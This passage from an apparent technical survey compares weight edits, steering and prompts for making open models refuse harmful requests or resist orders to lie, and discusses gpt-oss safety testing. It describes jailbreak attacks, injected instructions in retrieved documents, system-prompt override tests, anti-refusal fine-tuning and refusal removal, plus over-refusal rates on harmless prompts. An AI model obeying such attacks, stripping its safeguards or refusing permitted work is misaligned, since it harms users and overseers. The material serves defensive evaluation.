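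Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and training moves it to 0.53 in the refusing copy and 0.48 in the complying copy. The difference is 0.05. At a strength of 0.7, which Kasliwal and colleagues used for the crime category on Llama-3.1-8B, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.535.

Subtracting one copy from the other should cancel changes unrelated to refusing, such as a habit of starting with a stock phrase. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to refuse and used it directly, without the subtraction or a circuit mask. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, it refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. Because it lacked both the subtraction and the mask, this result doesn't separate their benefits.

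### Results in five categories

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused. The edit without a mask can change all the output channels.

| Category | Original model | CAST | Edit without a mask | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2% / 1.2% | 81.8% / 1.8% | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.6% / 2.6% |
| Hate | 61.8% / 1.4% | 79.2% / 2.6% | 79.6% / 0.8% | 83.6% / 1.0% |
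| Health | 12.2% / 1.2% | 45.2% / 1.8% | 49.2% / 13.8% | 51.4% / 10.8% |
| Legal | 4.4% / 1.2% | 38.2% / 2.6% | 46.8% / 7.6% | 42.6% / 6.2% |
| Sexual | 8.4% / 1.2% | 49.2% / 2.0% | 63.6% / 3.8% | 63.8% / 7.2% |

On crime, C-ΔΘ refused 418 of the 500 harmful prompts and 13 of the 500 harmless ones. The edit without a mask refused 430 and 77. It therefore caught 12 more harmful prompts but wrongly refused 64 more harmless ones. (Neither rate can be compared with the false-block rates of Anthropic's classifiers, which come from real traffic.)

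The mask helped most on crime. On hate speech, the edits with and without it were about equally selective. On sexual content, the edit without the mask refused fewer harmless prompts and the same share of harmful ones.

CAST also did well on this model. On crime, its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were both within two percentage points of C-ΔΘ's. On health, its refusal rate for harmful prompts was 6 points lower, but it wrongly refused only 1.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.8% for C-ΔΘ. C-ΔΘ had a much clearer advantage on Gemma-3-4B, where it refused 90.8% of crime prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones, compared with 78.4% and 19.4% for CAST. A developer choosing between them would have to test both on the model they plan to use.

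The health and legal results are weak. After the health edit, Llama-3.1-8B still answered almost half of the target prompts, and its over-refusal rate was above the paper's 10% cap for a usable model. On Gemma-3-12B, the health edit raised refusals only from 3.2% to 14.2%. The paper gives 12.8% as the highest over-refusal rate for any of its edits, but its results for legal prompts on Gemma-2-9B show 15.8%.

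Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the original models separate health and legal requests from ordinary ones less clearly. The prompts may also be part of the reason, since training a model to be helpful gives it little reason to refuse someone who feels unwell. Low refusal rates before the edit don't fully explain the weak results, because refusal of sexual content on Llama rose from 8.4% to 63.8%.

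The researchers' method of counting refusals could also have inflated the scores. They stopped every reply after 50 tokens and counted it as a refusal if either of two judge models labeled it as one. A reply that opened with a refusal and then helped would probably count as a refusal, and the edit trains only on the openings of replies. The second judge could choose only between "answered" and "refused", so it had no label for nonsensical replies like DINM's.

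General damage to the models seems limited, though. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, scores on the MMLU exam stayed within 1.5 points of the original, and scores on grade-school math stayed within 2.5. After Llama was edited to refuse sexual content, its score fell 8.5 points, the largest reported drop, on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

### How much the circuit matters

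Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap on crime to the circuit mask, but some of it could come from differences in training. The edit without a mask used an adapter and 25 passes through its data, while C-ΔΘ trained the selected weights directly for 8 passes.

Another of their experiments is fairer because it changes only the mask. They edited the lowest-scoring components instead of the highest-scoring ones, with the same data, strength and number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing the highest-scoring components raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 20 percentage points more than editing the lowest-scoring ones, averaged over the five categories. On Gemma-3-4B, the average advantage was less than 4 points, and in the health category, the model refused more harmful prompts when the lowest-scoring components were edited, but with far more false refusals.

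An unrestricted edit, which changes every layer, also did better on Gemma-3-4B than the main comparison suggests. At the strength used in that comparison, 1.5, the unrestricted edit for sexual content refused 99.0% of harmful prompts and 32.2% of harmless ones. At a strength of 1.0, it refused 83.0% and 3.6%. C-ΔΘ refused 74.2% and 3.2%, so it had no clear advantage in this category. Its strength may be easier to set, though, since the unrestricted edit's false refusals rose so sharply between 1.0 and 1.5.

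Researchers at the same lab, including two who worked on C-ΔΘ, later tested scoring methods more directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth et al., 2026). They scored rows of weights, each producing one output of a matrix, and set the rows that most encouraged compliance to zero. They did no fine-tuning, so any change in behavior had to come from the choice of rows.

On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 2% of rows for crime raised the refusal rate on crime prompts to 92.6%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer gave an average refusal rate of only 26.4%, so choosing the right layers was not enough.

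However, editing the top rows from either of two scoring methods produced refusals, even though only 3% to 6% of the rows on either list were on both. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are enough to produce it. This redundancy may explain why low-scoring components worked nearly as well on Gemma. It also means that a successful edit doesn't prove that the developer has found the part of the model that determines whether it refuses.

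Zeroing rows to block hate and crime lowered grade-school math scores by 22 to 34 points, and the medical and legal edits that zeroed about 10% of rows lowered them to zero. C-ΔΘ makes gentler changes and mostly preserved math ability, so we can't infer much about C-ΔΘ from these losses.

The over-refusal results are more relevant, because both papers measure refusals of harmless requests with the same easy prompts. The models that Eswar and colleagues edited to refuse hate and crime refused at most 8% of those prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. C-ΔΘ's refusal rate of 2.6% could also rise on harder prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their edited models may refuse harmless borderline prompts, such as a novelist's question about a heist. Developers should test for this before using an edited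 model.

### Edits that spread to other categories

The circuits for different categories overlap heavily. On Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of circuits shared about 73% of their channels on average, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An edit for one category can therefore affect the others.

Kasliwal and colleagues saw this on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests across 44 kinds of harm. The original Llama model refused 75.0% of them. After an edit for any single category, it refused 88.4% to 96.4%. For instance, the crime edit raised refusals on a group of legal and tax requests from 65% to 100%, though these groups are small.

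This is useful if the developer wants to block all of those requests, but it is a problem for, say, a health service that wants its chatbot to refuse legal advice and answer medical questions. The paper doesn't report how often a model with only a legal edit refuses the mild health prompts, so a developer would need to check every category the product should answer. CAST allows more control because each category has its own condition and threshold.

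### Jailbreaks and other rewording

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests written in the style of real users' jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.0% of them before editing and between 53.4% and 92.4% afterwards, depending on which category the edit targeted. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 0% to between 33.0% and 88.6%. The training prompts contained no jailbreaks, so these gains show that the edits also affect wording they weren't trained on.

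The gains didn't closely follow the categories the edits targeted. On Llama, the edit for sexual content did best, although the collection covers many kinds of harm. The hate-speech edit did worst on both models. This fits with the overlap between circuits and suggests that the edits partly raise a general tendency to refuse.

A general tendency like that can also affect harmless requests, as it did with Granite Guardian 3 2B. The paper's jailbreak results cover only harmful requests, so they can't rule out the same problem. A fairer test would put harmless requests into the same jailbreak styles and report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

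Smaller models gained less. Llama-3.2-1B refused 25.8% of WildJailbreak requests before editing and no more than 48.4% after any of the edits.

The result can also depend on how replies are scored. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the researchers used two methods: a search for stock refusal phrases, and Llama Guard, which judges whether a reply is safe. After the crime edit on Gemma-3-12B, the refusal rate measured by phrase search fell from 97.1% to 40.2%, while Llama Guard's score rose from 99.4% to 100%. The edited model was probably refusing in words that the search didn't recognize. But Llama Guard would also rate a safe reply as safe if it wasn't a refusal, so neither score shows how often the model refused.

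All the attacks came from existing collections, and Kasliwal and colleagues left attacks designed against the edited weights for later work. Such attacks could be much more successful, as attacks designed against public guardrails were. WildJailbreak also doesn't compare a plain request with a rewording of it, and the main tests include no translations. A developer could fill part of this gap by paraphrasing and translating the 500 test prompts in each category.

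The researchers trained each edit with only one random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs, and differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance. They also did little human checking of the judges. Their largest model has 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

### Removing an edit

For a 20% mask on Llama-3.1-8B, the changed weights take about 0.7 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with 16 gigabytes for the whole model. A developer can therefore save αΔθ for many edits without using much storage, and subtract it later if needed.

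Rounding can make the subtraction inexact. For example, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so adding 0.0015 to a weight of 0.5 gives 0.5 again. The format has finer steps just below 0.5, so subtracting 0.0015 later gives about 0.498. The weight ends up lower than it started, although the edit never changed it. To avoid this, a developer only has to keep the original values of the edited weights, not the whole model.

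Further training creates a bigger problem. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five open models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. One of the edits made the models refuse less. After one kind of fine-tuning, it lost an average of 69% of its effect on refusals, even though only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. Yet on average across all the runs, only 0.4% of the edit itself was reversed in the weights.

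So a developer can't determine whether an edit still works by inspecting the weights. In a second training setup, with different data and a different algorithm, the edit lost only 2% of its effect, so how well an edit survives depends heavily on the later training. Glass and colleagues tested an edit that removes refusals, and an edit that adds them might be more or less durable. They recommend testing the behavior again after any further training. Subtracting an old edit from a model that has since had more training also requires a new test, as DINM's successive edits do.

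### Merging two categories

A developer who wants to block several categories can merge their edits. For two categories, Kasliwal and colleagues average the differences wherever both circuits include a weight, and halve the difference wherever only one does. This is the same as adding half of each edit:

θ′ = θ₀ + ½(α₁Δθ₁ + α₂Δθ₂)

Both differences start from the same original model, unlike DINM's successive edits, so their order doesn't matter. But the merged model may refuse less than the separate models did.

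| Model and merged edits | Category | Refused with its own edit | Refused after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual and health | Health | 53.0% | 39.6% |
| | Sexual | 88.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sexual and health | Health | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| | Sexual | 51.8% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime, hate and sexual | Crime | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| | Hate | 88.2% | 82.2% |
| | Sexual | 51.8% | 43.4% |

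On Gemma, merging also cut refusals of harmless prompts from about 6% to 1.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as a sign that merging makes the edit more selective. But merging also halves each edit, and a weaker edit would normally cause fewer refusals of all prompts, harmful or harmless. They would have to test each edit alone at half strength to tell the two explanations apart.

The losses vary too much for a developer to predict from the results for each category alone. On Llama-3.2-3B, refusals of sexual content fell by 19 points when that category was merged with health and by 8 when it was merged with crime and hate. A developer therefore has to test each combination, and five categories allow 26 combinations of two or more.

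If the developer subtracts the health half from a merged model, the edit for sexual content remains at half strength. To restore it to full strength, the developer has to start again from the original weights and test that version. With CAST, an operator can delete the rule for one category and leave the others as they are, but still has to check the remaining rules.

Newer research may make edits easier to combine at runtime. A small change to a weight matrix, Δ*W*, adds Δ*Wx* to its output for an input *x*, which shifts the model's internal state much as steering does. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that the two are approximately equivalent, though this may not hold for large changes. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) use a similar approximation to turn weight changes into steering vectors, and report better control of both single and combined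 behaviors than with existing steering methods. If this also works for refusals by category, an operator could switch each category's refusals on or off without building a new checkpoint, but would again need the runtime hooks that C-ΔΘ was designed to avoid.

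## Rescaling selected weights: an edit tested on prompt formats it had not seen

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compares a weight edit, activation steering and a system prompt on the same tasks, using small open models. This edit multiplies selected weights by a fixed number, whereas C-ΔΘ adds a calculated difference to the weights, so the two edits are undone differently.

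The researchers tested the edit on instructions to lie and to give sexist answers. An edited model that resists such an instruction usually answers the question truthfully or fairly rather than refusing to reply. The results therefore apply to refusal only by analogy. In both cases, the developer wants the model to disregard an instruction it would otherwise follow.

### How the edit chooses weights

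The method starts with pairs of prompts that ask the same question with opposite instructions. For lying, the researchers asked the model 25 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", once with instructions to answer falsely and once with instructions to answer truthfully, and recorded its internal activity. The method needs no training or example replies.

Each layer of the model multiplies a list of input numbers, called channels, by a weight matrix *W*. The weight *W*ᵢⱼ connects channel *j* to output *i*. To measure how active a channel is on one prompt, the researchers square its value at every token, add up the squares and take the square root. They average this over the false-answer prompts to get *F*ⱼ, and over the truthful ones to get *T*ⱼ. The contrast for the channel is

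*c*ⱼ = *vF*ⱼ − (1 − *v*)*T*ⱼ, where *v* = *r* / (1 + *r*)

For lying, they set *r* to 0.37. The contrast is then positive only if the channel is more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, times as active under orders to lie. Each weight gets a score:

*s*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| *c*ⱼ

In each matrix, the edit takes the 4% of weights with the highest scores and multiplies them by 1 + α:

*W*′ᵢⱼ = (1 + α)*W*ᵢⱼ

If α is between −1 and 0, the weight shrinks. At −1 it becomes zero, and below −1 it changes sign.

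An invented matrix has two channels and four weights. Channel 1 has an activity of 6 when the model is told to lie and 1 when it is told to be truthful, and channel 2 has 5 and 4. With *v* at 0.27, the contrasts are 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 1 = 0.89 and 0.27 × 5 − 0.73 × 4 = −1.57. Channel 1's weights, 0.4 and −0.1, score 0.36 and 0.09, and channel 2's weights, 0.9 and 0.3, score −1.41 and −0.47. An edit that rescales one weight in four would choose the 0.4, although 0.9 is larger, because channel 2 is almost as active when the model is told to be truthful. At an α of −0.5 the chosen weight becomes 0.2, and at −1.25 it becomes −0.1.

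Most of the 4% did not need to be edited. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had positive scores, and the rest of the selection was mostly weights close to zero. Editing only the positive-score weights worked as well on average as the full edit, while editing only the others had almost no effect.

### Orders to lie

The main test, LIARS' BENCH, includes 537 items in which the system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. A reply counts as honest if it matches the answer the unedited model gives when asked plainly. The researchers used half of the items to choose settings for every method and the other half to test them. They excluded any setting that raised perplexity by 15% or more. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

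The table gives the share of honest replies. Steering added one vector at one layer, and the system prompt told the model to be truthful whatever other instructions it received.

| Model | Edit | Steering | Honest system prompt | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 31.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8% | 78.1% | 81.7% | 68.4% |
| Falcon3-3B | 90.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 80.9% |
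| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.4% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Reported average, five models | 84.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 63.0% |

The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically significant on three of the five models. The fifth was a version of OLMo-2, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. Its main table gives results for the version with 7 billion parameters, while the edit's average of 84.9% fits the version with 1 billion. (With the printed figures, the average would be 87.2%.)

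The paper's results for OLMo-2-7B disagree on whether the edit or the honest prompt scored higher. The main table puts the edit ahead, 72.5% to 69.1%, but the comparison of model sizes puts the prompt ahead, 77.5% to 60.3%. On OLMo-2-1B, the prompt was about 3 points ahead, which is within the margin of error. A developer has little reason to prefer the edit under either set of results.

On a second test, AI Liar, the unedited models gave honest replies 54.5% of the time on average. The rate was 79.4% with the edit, 74.8% with steering and 53.8% with the honest prompt, so the prompt didn't help on average. A developer who had tested the prompt only on LIARS' BENCH would have greatly overestimated its effect.

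The edit also benefited from a larger search. The researchers tried at least 30 settings for it on each model, compared with 15 for steering and 3 for the prompt. The settings included five sets of paired prompts, some of which presented the false answer as fiction or as an honest mistake. When the researchers used the single best set for every model, the edit's lead fell to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and disappeared on AI Liar. Developers can tune an edit for their own model, but without tuning they probably won't get the full lead.

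Grading introduced errors too. An early keyword-search program favored the edit by about 30 points, until the researchers added a model as a judge. Human raters then checked a small sample, chosen to include many replies on which two judge models disagreed. The main judge had scored steering 25 points higher for honesty than the raters did, and the honest prompt 28 points higher, but it had no clear bias on the edit. The edit's lead could therefore be larger than the table shows.

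The edit also works on larger models, but a prompt can work too. On LIARS' BENCH, Qwen2.5-32B scored 99.0% with the honest prompt, slightly better than with the edit. On AI Liar, it scored 32.9% with the prompt and 83.0% with the edit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that the argument for editing large models depends on deployments where the developer doesn't control the prompt.

### Orders to be sexist

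For the second behavior, the researchers built a separate edit from 25 questions about gender, paired with instructions to answer either fairly or in a sexist way. They tested it on 116 new items, again with five models, and had another model judge the answers.

| Method | Sexist replies, average |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.9% |
| Steering | 50.9% |
| Fairness prompt | 30.2% |
| Edit | 24.3% |
| Edit and fairness prompt | 11.9% |

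The edit outperformed the prompt by 5.9 points on average (95% interval 1.6 to 10.2), but the difference was significant for only one individual model, OLMo-2-1B. Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the judge did. They found sexist content in 38% of replies from the edited models, 48% of replies with the prompt and 53% with neither, but they rated only 40 replies for each.

Combining the edit with the prompt worked best on every model. Llama failed on 38 of the 116 items with the edit alone and on 44 with the prompt alone, but only 19 items failed in both cases. With both methods, it failed on 6. Against orders to lie, Llama did about as well with the edit alone as with both.

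### Seven prompt formats

To see whether the edit carries over to new prompt formats, the researchers wrote 1,302 general-knowledge facts in seven of them:

- an order to lie in the system prompt
- an order in the user's message
- an order hidden in a retrieved document
- a multiple-choice question
- a question with a one-word answer, true or false
- a conversation that already contains a false answer, after which the user asks again
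- a request for a paragraph-length answer

For each format, they built one edit and one steering vector from 200 pairs of prompts, then tested both on all seven formats. The test used different facts and different wordings of the order. Here the edit set the selected weights to zero.

The single-turn columns in the table show results only for formats that weren't used to build the edit or vector. The multi-turn columns show results for the conversation format, averaged over all seven ways of building the edit or vector.

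| Model | Single-turn: edit | Single-turn: steering | Single-turn: unedited | Multi-turn: edit | Multi-turn: steering | Multi-turn: unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 63.5% | 33.4% | 90.3% | 71.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 82.6% | 60.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 72.9% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Falcon3-3B | 93.6% | 86.0% | 84.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
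| Average | 95.8% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 73.6% | 69.5% | 52.1% |

In single-turn formats, the edit did better than steering on all four models and was much less sensitive to the format used to build it. In the worst of the 36 combinations of a build format with a different single-turn test format, the edited models gave honest replies 87.9% of the time on average, compared with 54.8% for steering. One steering vector for Llama scored only 15.4% in its worst format.

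When the researchers replaced the order to lie with an order to be truthful, the unedited models averaged 97.1%. The edit came within about 3 points of that on every model. But the study didn't test a system prompt calling for honesty alongside the order to lie, so it doesn't show that the edit works better on new formats than a prompt would.

The edit's advantage over steering may come partly from acting in more places, since it changed weights throughout the model while steering acted at one layer. In the main tests, steering at several layers narrowed the edit's lead on LIARS' BENCH from 6.7 points to 4.2 but did slightly worse than single-layer steering on AI Liar. Schapiro (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, found a similar pattern with an earlier weight edit meant to make models more creative. Steering matched the edit on one creativity test, but its benefit didn't carry over to two others.

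In conversations, the edit no longer did best on Phi and Falcon. It made both models less honest, and steering did slightly better than the edit on both. In a separate multi-turn test, the edits from the main comparison scored 26 points below an honest prompt on Phi and 30 points below steering on Falcon.

This is probably because the edited weights matter mostly while the model reads the order, not while it writes the answer. If the conversation already contains a lie, the model may continue from that lie. When the researchers built an edit from such conversations, it raised multi-turn honesty on Phi to 73.1%, from 47.9% with the usual edit, but lowered honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 88.4% to 68.0%. A refusal edit could have the same weakness, so its tests should include conversations in which the model has already complied once.

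Translating the system prompt's instruction into Spanish or Chinese gave mixed results. The edited Phi stayed 93% to 94% honest, ahead of the honest prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, the honest prompt beat the edit by about 3 points, and on OLMo-2-1B, both alternatives beat it, by up to 9 points. The researchers conclude that the edits, which came from English prompts, are partly language-specific.

### Stories, role-play and exams

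Some instructions to say false things are legitimate, such as a request for a story in which a character asserts something untrue. The researchers wrote 150 instructions of this kind. Llama complied with 96.7% of them before the edit and 68.0% afterwards. Compliance fell by 8 to 12 percentage points on Phi, Falcon and Qwen2.5-3B, and rose slightly on OLMo-2-1B.

The edited models refused at most 3% of these requests. When they failed to comply, they usually wrote something but corrected the false claim or had the character admit it was false. Role-play compliance fell most on Llama, from 98% to 54%. An over-refusal test would have missed nearly all of these failures. The alternatives also reduced compliance, steering by 33 points on Llama and the honest prompt by 17 points on Qwen2.5-3B.

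The edit against sexism also made the models worse at following harmless instructions about style, such as talking like a pirate. Llama followed 95.8% of them before the edit and 79.2% after, and Qwen2.5-3B followed 87.5% before and 66.7% after. There were only 24 instructions, so these drops amount to 4 and 5 more failures.

One explanation is that the edit weakens obedience to certain kinds of orders in general. Llama's edit against sexism, built without any prompts about lying, raised the model's honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%. Edits against lying had no such effect when the model had an incentive to lie but had not been told to. This overlap between sexism and lying resembles the overlap between C-ΔΘ's categories, and it could also make it difficult to control one behavior without affecting another.

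The edit reduced general ability more than the alternatives did. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the edits against lying.

| Test | Edit | Steering | Honest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | −3.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| IFEval (detailed instructions) | −6.2 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

Some losses were larger than the averages. Phi's IFEval score fell by 12 points and Llama's MMLU score by 8.4. The MMLU scores come from the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters. When the researchers had Llama write answers to questions that the unedited model got right, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 60.5%. Perplexity had stayed within its limit, so a developer can't rely on it to detect this kind of damage.

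Checking MMLU scores when choosing settings would help. When the MMLU loss was capped at 5 points, the edit still led on average on both lying tests.

### A multiplicative edit for refusals

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) also multiply selected weights, but to strengthen refusals instead of weakening obedience. They look for two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One kind reacts to a harmful word in the prompt, and the other pushes the model toward refusing. They double the output weights of the top 3% of each kind. On some models, they also multiply the output weights of 1% of the neurons by 1.5.

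The paper tested six open models with GCG, an automated attack that adds tokens to a prompt, and optimized the attacks against the edited weights. Safe replies rose from about 43% to 71%, averaged across the per-model results, though the paper's own average is 69.7%. Llama Guard judged whether replies were safe, and a safe reply isn't necessarily a refusal.

The edit's effect on reworded requests depended heavily on the attack. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe replies from 4% to 93% against a program that evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, but only from 4% to 20% against one in which an attacker model keeps rephrasing the request. Both programs produce readable text, but a developer who had tested only the first would have greatly overestimated the edit's protection against the second.

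Chu and colleagues compared their edit with steering and with SmoothLLM, a defense that runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt. On three models under GCG attacks, safe replies averaged 98% with the edit, 97% with SmoothLLM and 83% with steering. SmoothLLM needed about six times the usual computation. These attacks were probably easier than those optimized against the edited weights, since Mistral gave 95% safe replies here but only 62% in that test.

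The edit also increased over-refusal. On 1,000 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, refusals rose on five of the six models, by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Mistral had the largest increase, from 31.6% to 48.3%, though the paper calls these changes marginal.

The strength of the edit also has to be chosen carefully. When only the attention heads were edited, Llama 2 gave safe replies to 85% of the GCG attacks with scaling factors of 2, but to only 5% with factors of 3.

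### Dividing the edit out again

If an edit multiplies selected weights by a known nonzero factor, the developer can divide by that factor to recover the original weights, up to rounding. If the factor is zero, every selected weight becomes zero, and the original values can't be calculated from the edited weights. The developer then needs the original checkpoint, or at least a saved copy of the deleted values.

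Some factors avoid rounding errors. Computers store weights in binary, where multiplying by 2, 4 or 1/8 changes only the exponent and leaves the significant digits unchanged. GNU's *Scaling by Powers of the Base* describes such scaling as exact, provided that the result fits the number format. The non-zero factors that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected for their main tests (−1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and 1/4) were all of this kind. To undo a factor of −1/4, a developer multiplies by −4. Only weights close to the smallest size the format can store could come back wrong.

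The factor of 1.5 that Chu and colleagues used for neurons is harder to undo exactly. In bfloat16, neighboring weights of about 0.676 and 0.680 both become 1.016 when multiplied by 1.5 and rounded. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.676 for both, so the weight that was 0.680 is not restored.

Two of the ten edits selected for the main lying tests deleted the selected weights completely, as did every edit in the seven-format study. Division therefore can't undo the edits with the best evidence on new formats. Multiplying the weights by −1/8 is close to deletion and exactly reversible, but nobody has tested it across the seven formats.

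The developer also has to know which weights to restore. The researchers' record of the selection took 6.5 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters because it used a whole byte for each weight. Using one bit per weight would shrink the record to about 0.8 gigabytes. Saving the original values of the selected 4%, about 260 million weights, would take another 0.5 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and would let the developer undo even a deletion.

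Division restores the original weights only if nobody has trained the model since the edit. If later training adds *d* to an edited weight, the model stores *fw* + *d*, and dividing by *f* gives *w* + *d*/*f*. With a factor of −1/4, that is *w* − 4*d*, so the rollback reverses the later change and makes it four times as large. Subtracting an additive edit would leave *w* + *d*, with the later training intact. To undo a multiplicative edit after more training, the developer has to subtract the edit's original change to each weight, (*f* − 1)*w*, which again requires the original values.

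## OpenAI's open-weight models: when users control the whole system

A developer can undo a bad edit only if it controls the copies of the model that people use. OpenAI gave up that control over two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025, when it released their weights for anyone to download, modify and use. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller one runs with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so people can use both without OpenAI's servers or the filters that run there.

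A company that hosts a model can send every request through a filter. It can also publish a filter for an open model, as OpenAI did that October with its guardrail model gpt-oss-safeguard, but anyone who runs the open model can leave the filter out. Refusals trained into the weights come with every copy, but anyone who has a copy can alter those weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company couldn't then add safeguards or revoke access.

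### What OpenAI trained into the weights

OpenAI first removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse harmful requests through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's safety policies directly and reasons about them before answering. It also trained the models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. A company that hosts gpt-oss for other developers can therefore set rules in the system message that those developers shouldn't be able to override.

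The table compares the results with those of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. In the first two rows, automated graders checked only that a reply wasn't unsafe, so a reply could pass without being a refusal.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, worst of 4 categories | 97.9% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Realistic long conversations, worst of 11 categories | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
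| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Following the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

The models did better against jailbreaks than in some of the realistic conversations, probably because OpenAI wrote the conversations to be difficult and added the jailbreaks to easier requests. The jailbreaks were also already known, and as with the public guardrail models, a high score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

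The last two rows matter to anyone who plans to control gpt-oss with a system prompt. OpenAI warns that this may work less well than with o4-mini. It also points out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist any jailbreaks they encounter, which customers of a hosted model often can't do. The same access also lets people remove the model's refusals.

### Fine-tuning the model for misuse

These scores describe the models as released, not as someone might modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for misuse before releasing it. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

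Before releasing the model, OpenAI first trained it to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. This confirmed that a capable attacker could remove the model's refusals.

The researchers then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training hardly helped, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

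OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI uses that label for models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The company also judged that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model without such training scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

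The case for releasing the weights therefore rested on the model's limited abilities, so it would hold even if every user removed the refusals. It is a good argument for a model of that strength, but it weakens as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

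They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

The tests may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because the training data were fairly small and the software tools around the model were simple. OpenAI had three outside parties review its methods and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. But the weights will remain available when attackers have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. If a later test put the model in the High category, OpenAI could warn people but couldn't withdraw it.

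Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should therefore set stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would be more durable than training it to refuse, if it worked, because an attacker would have to teach the model the subject again. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, yet after anti-refusal training the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. More thorough filtering might do better, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even complete removal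 doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the removed material.

### Refusals that are meant to last

Research since 2024 has found that refusal in many open chat models depends on a compact internal feature that can be removed by editing the weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) first showed this in 13 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards survive later modification.

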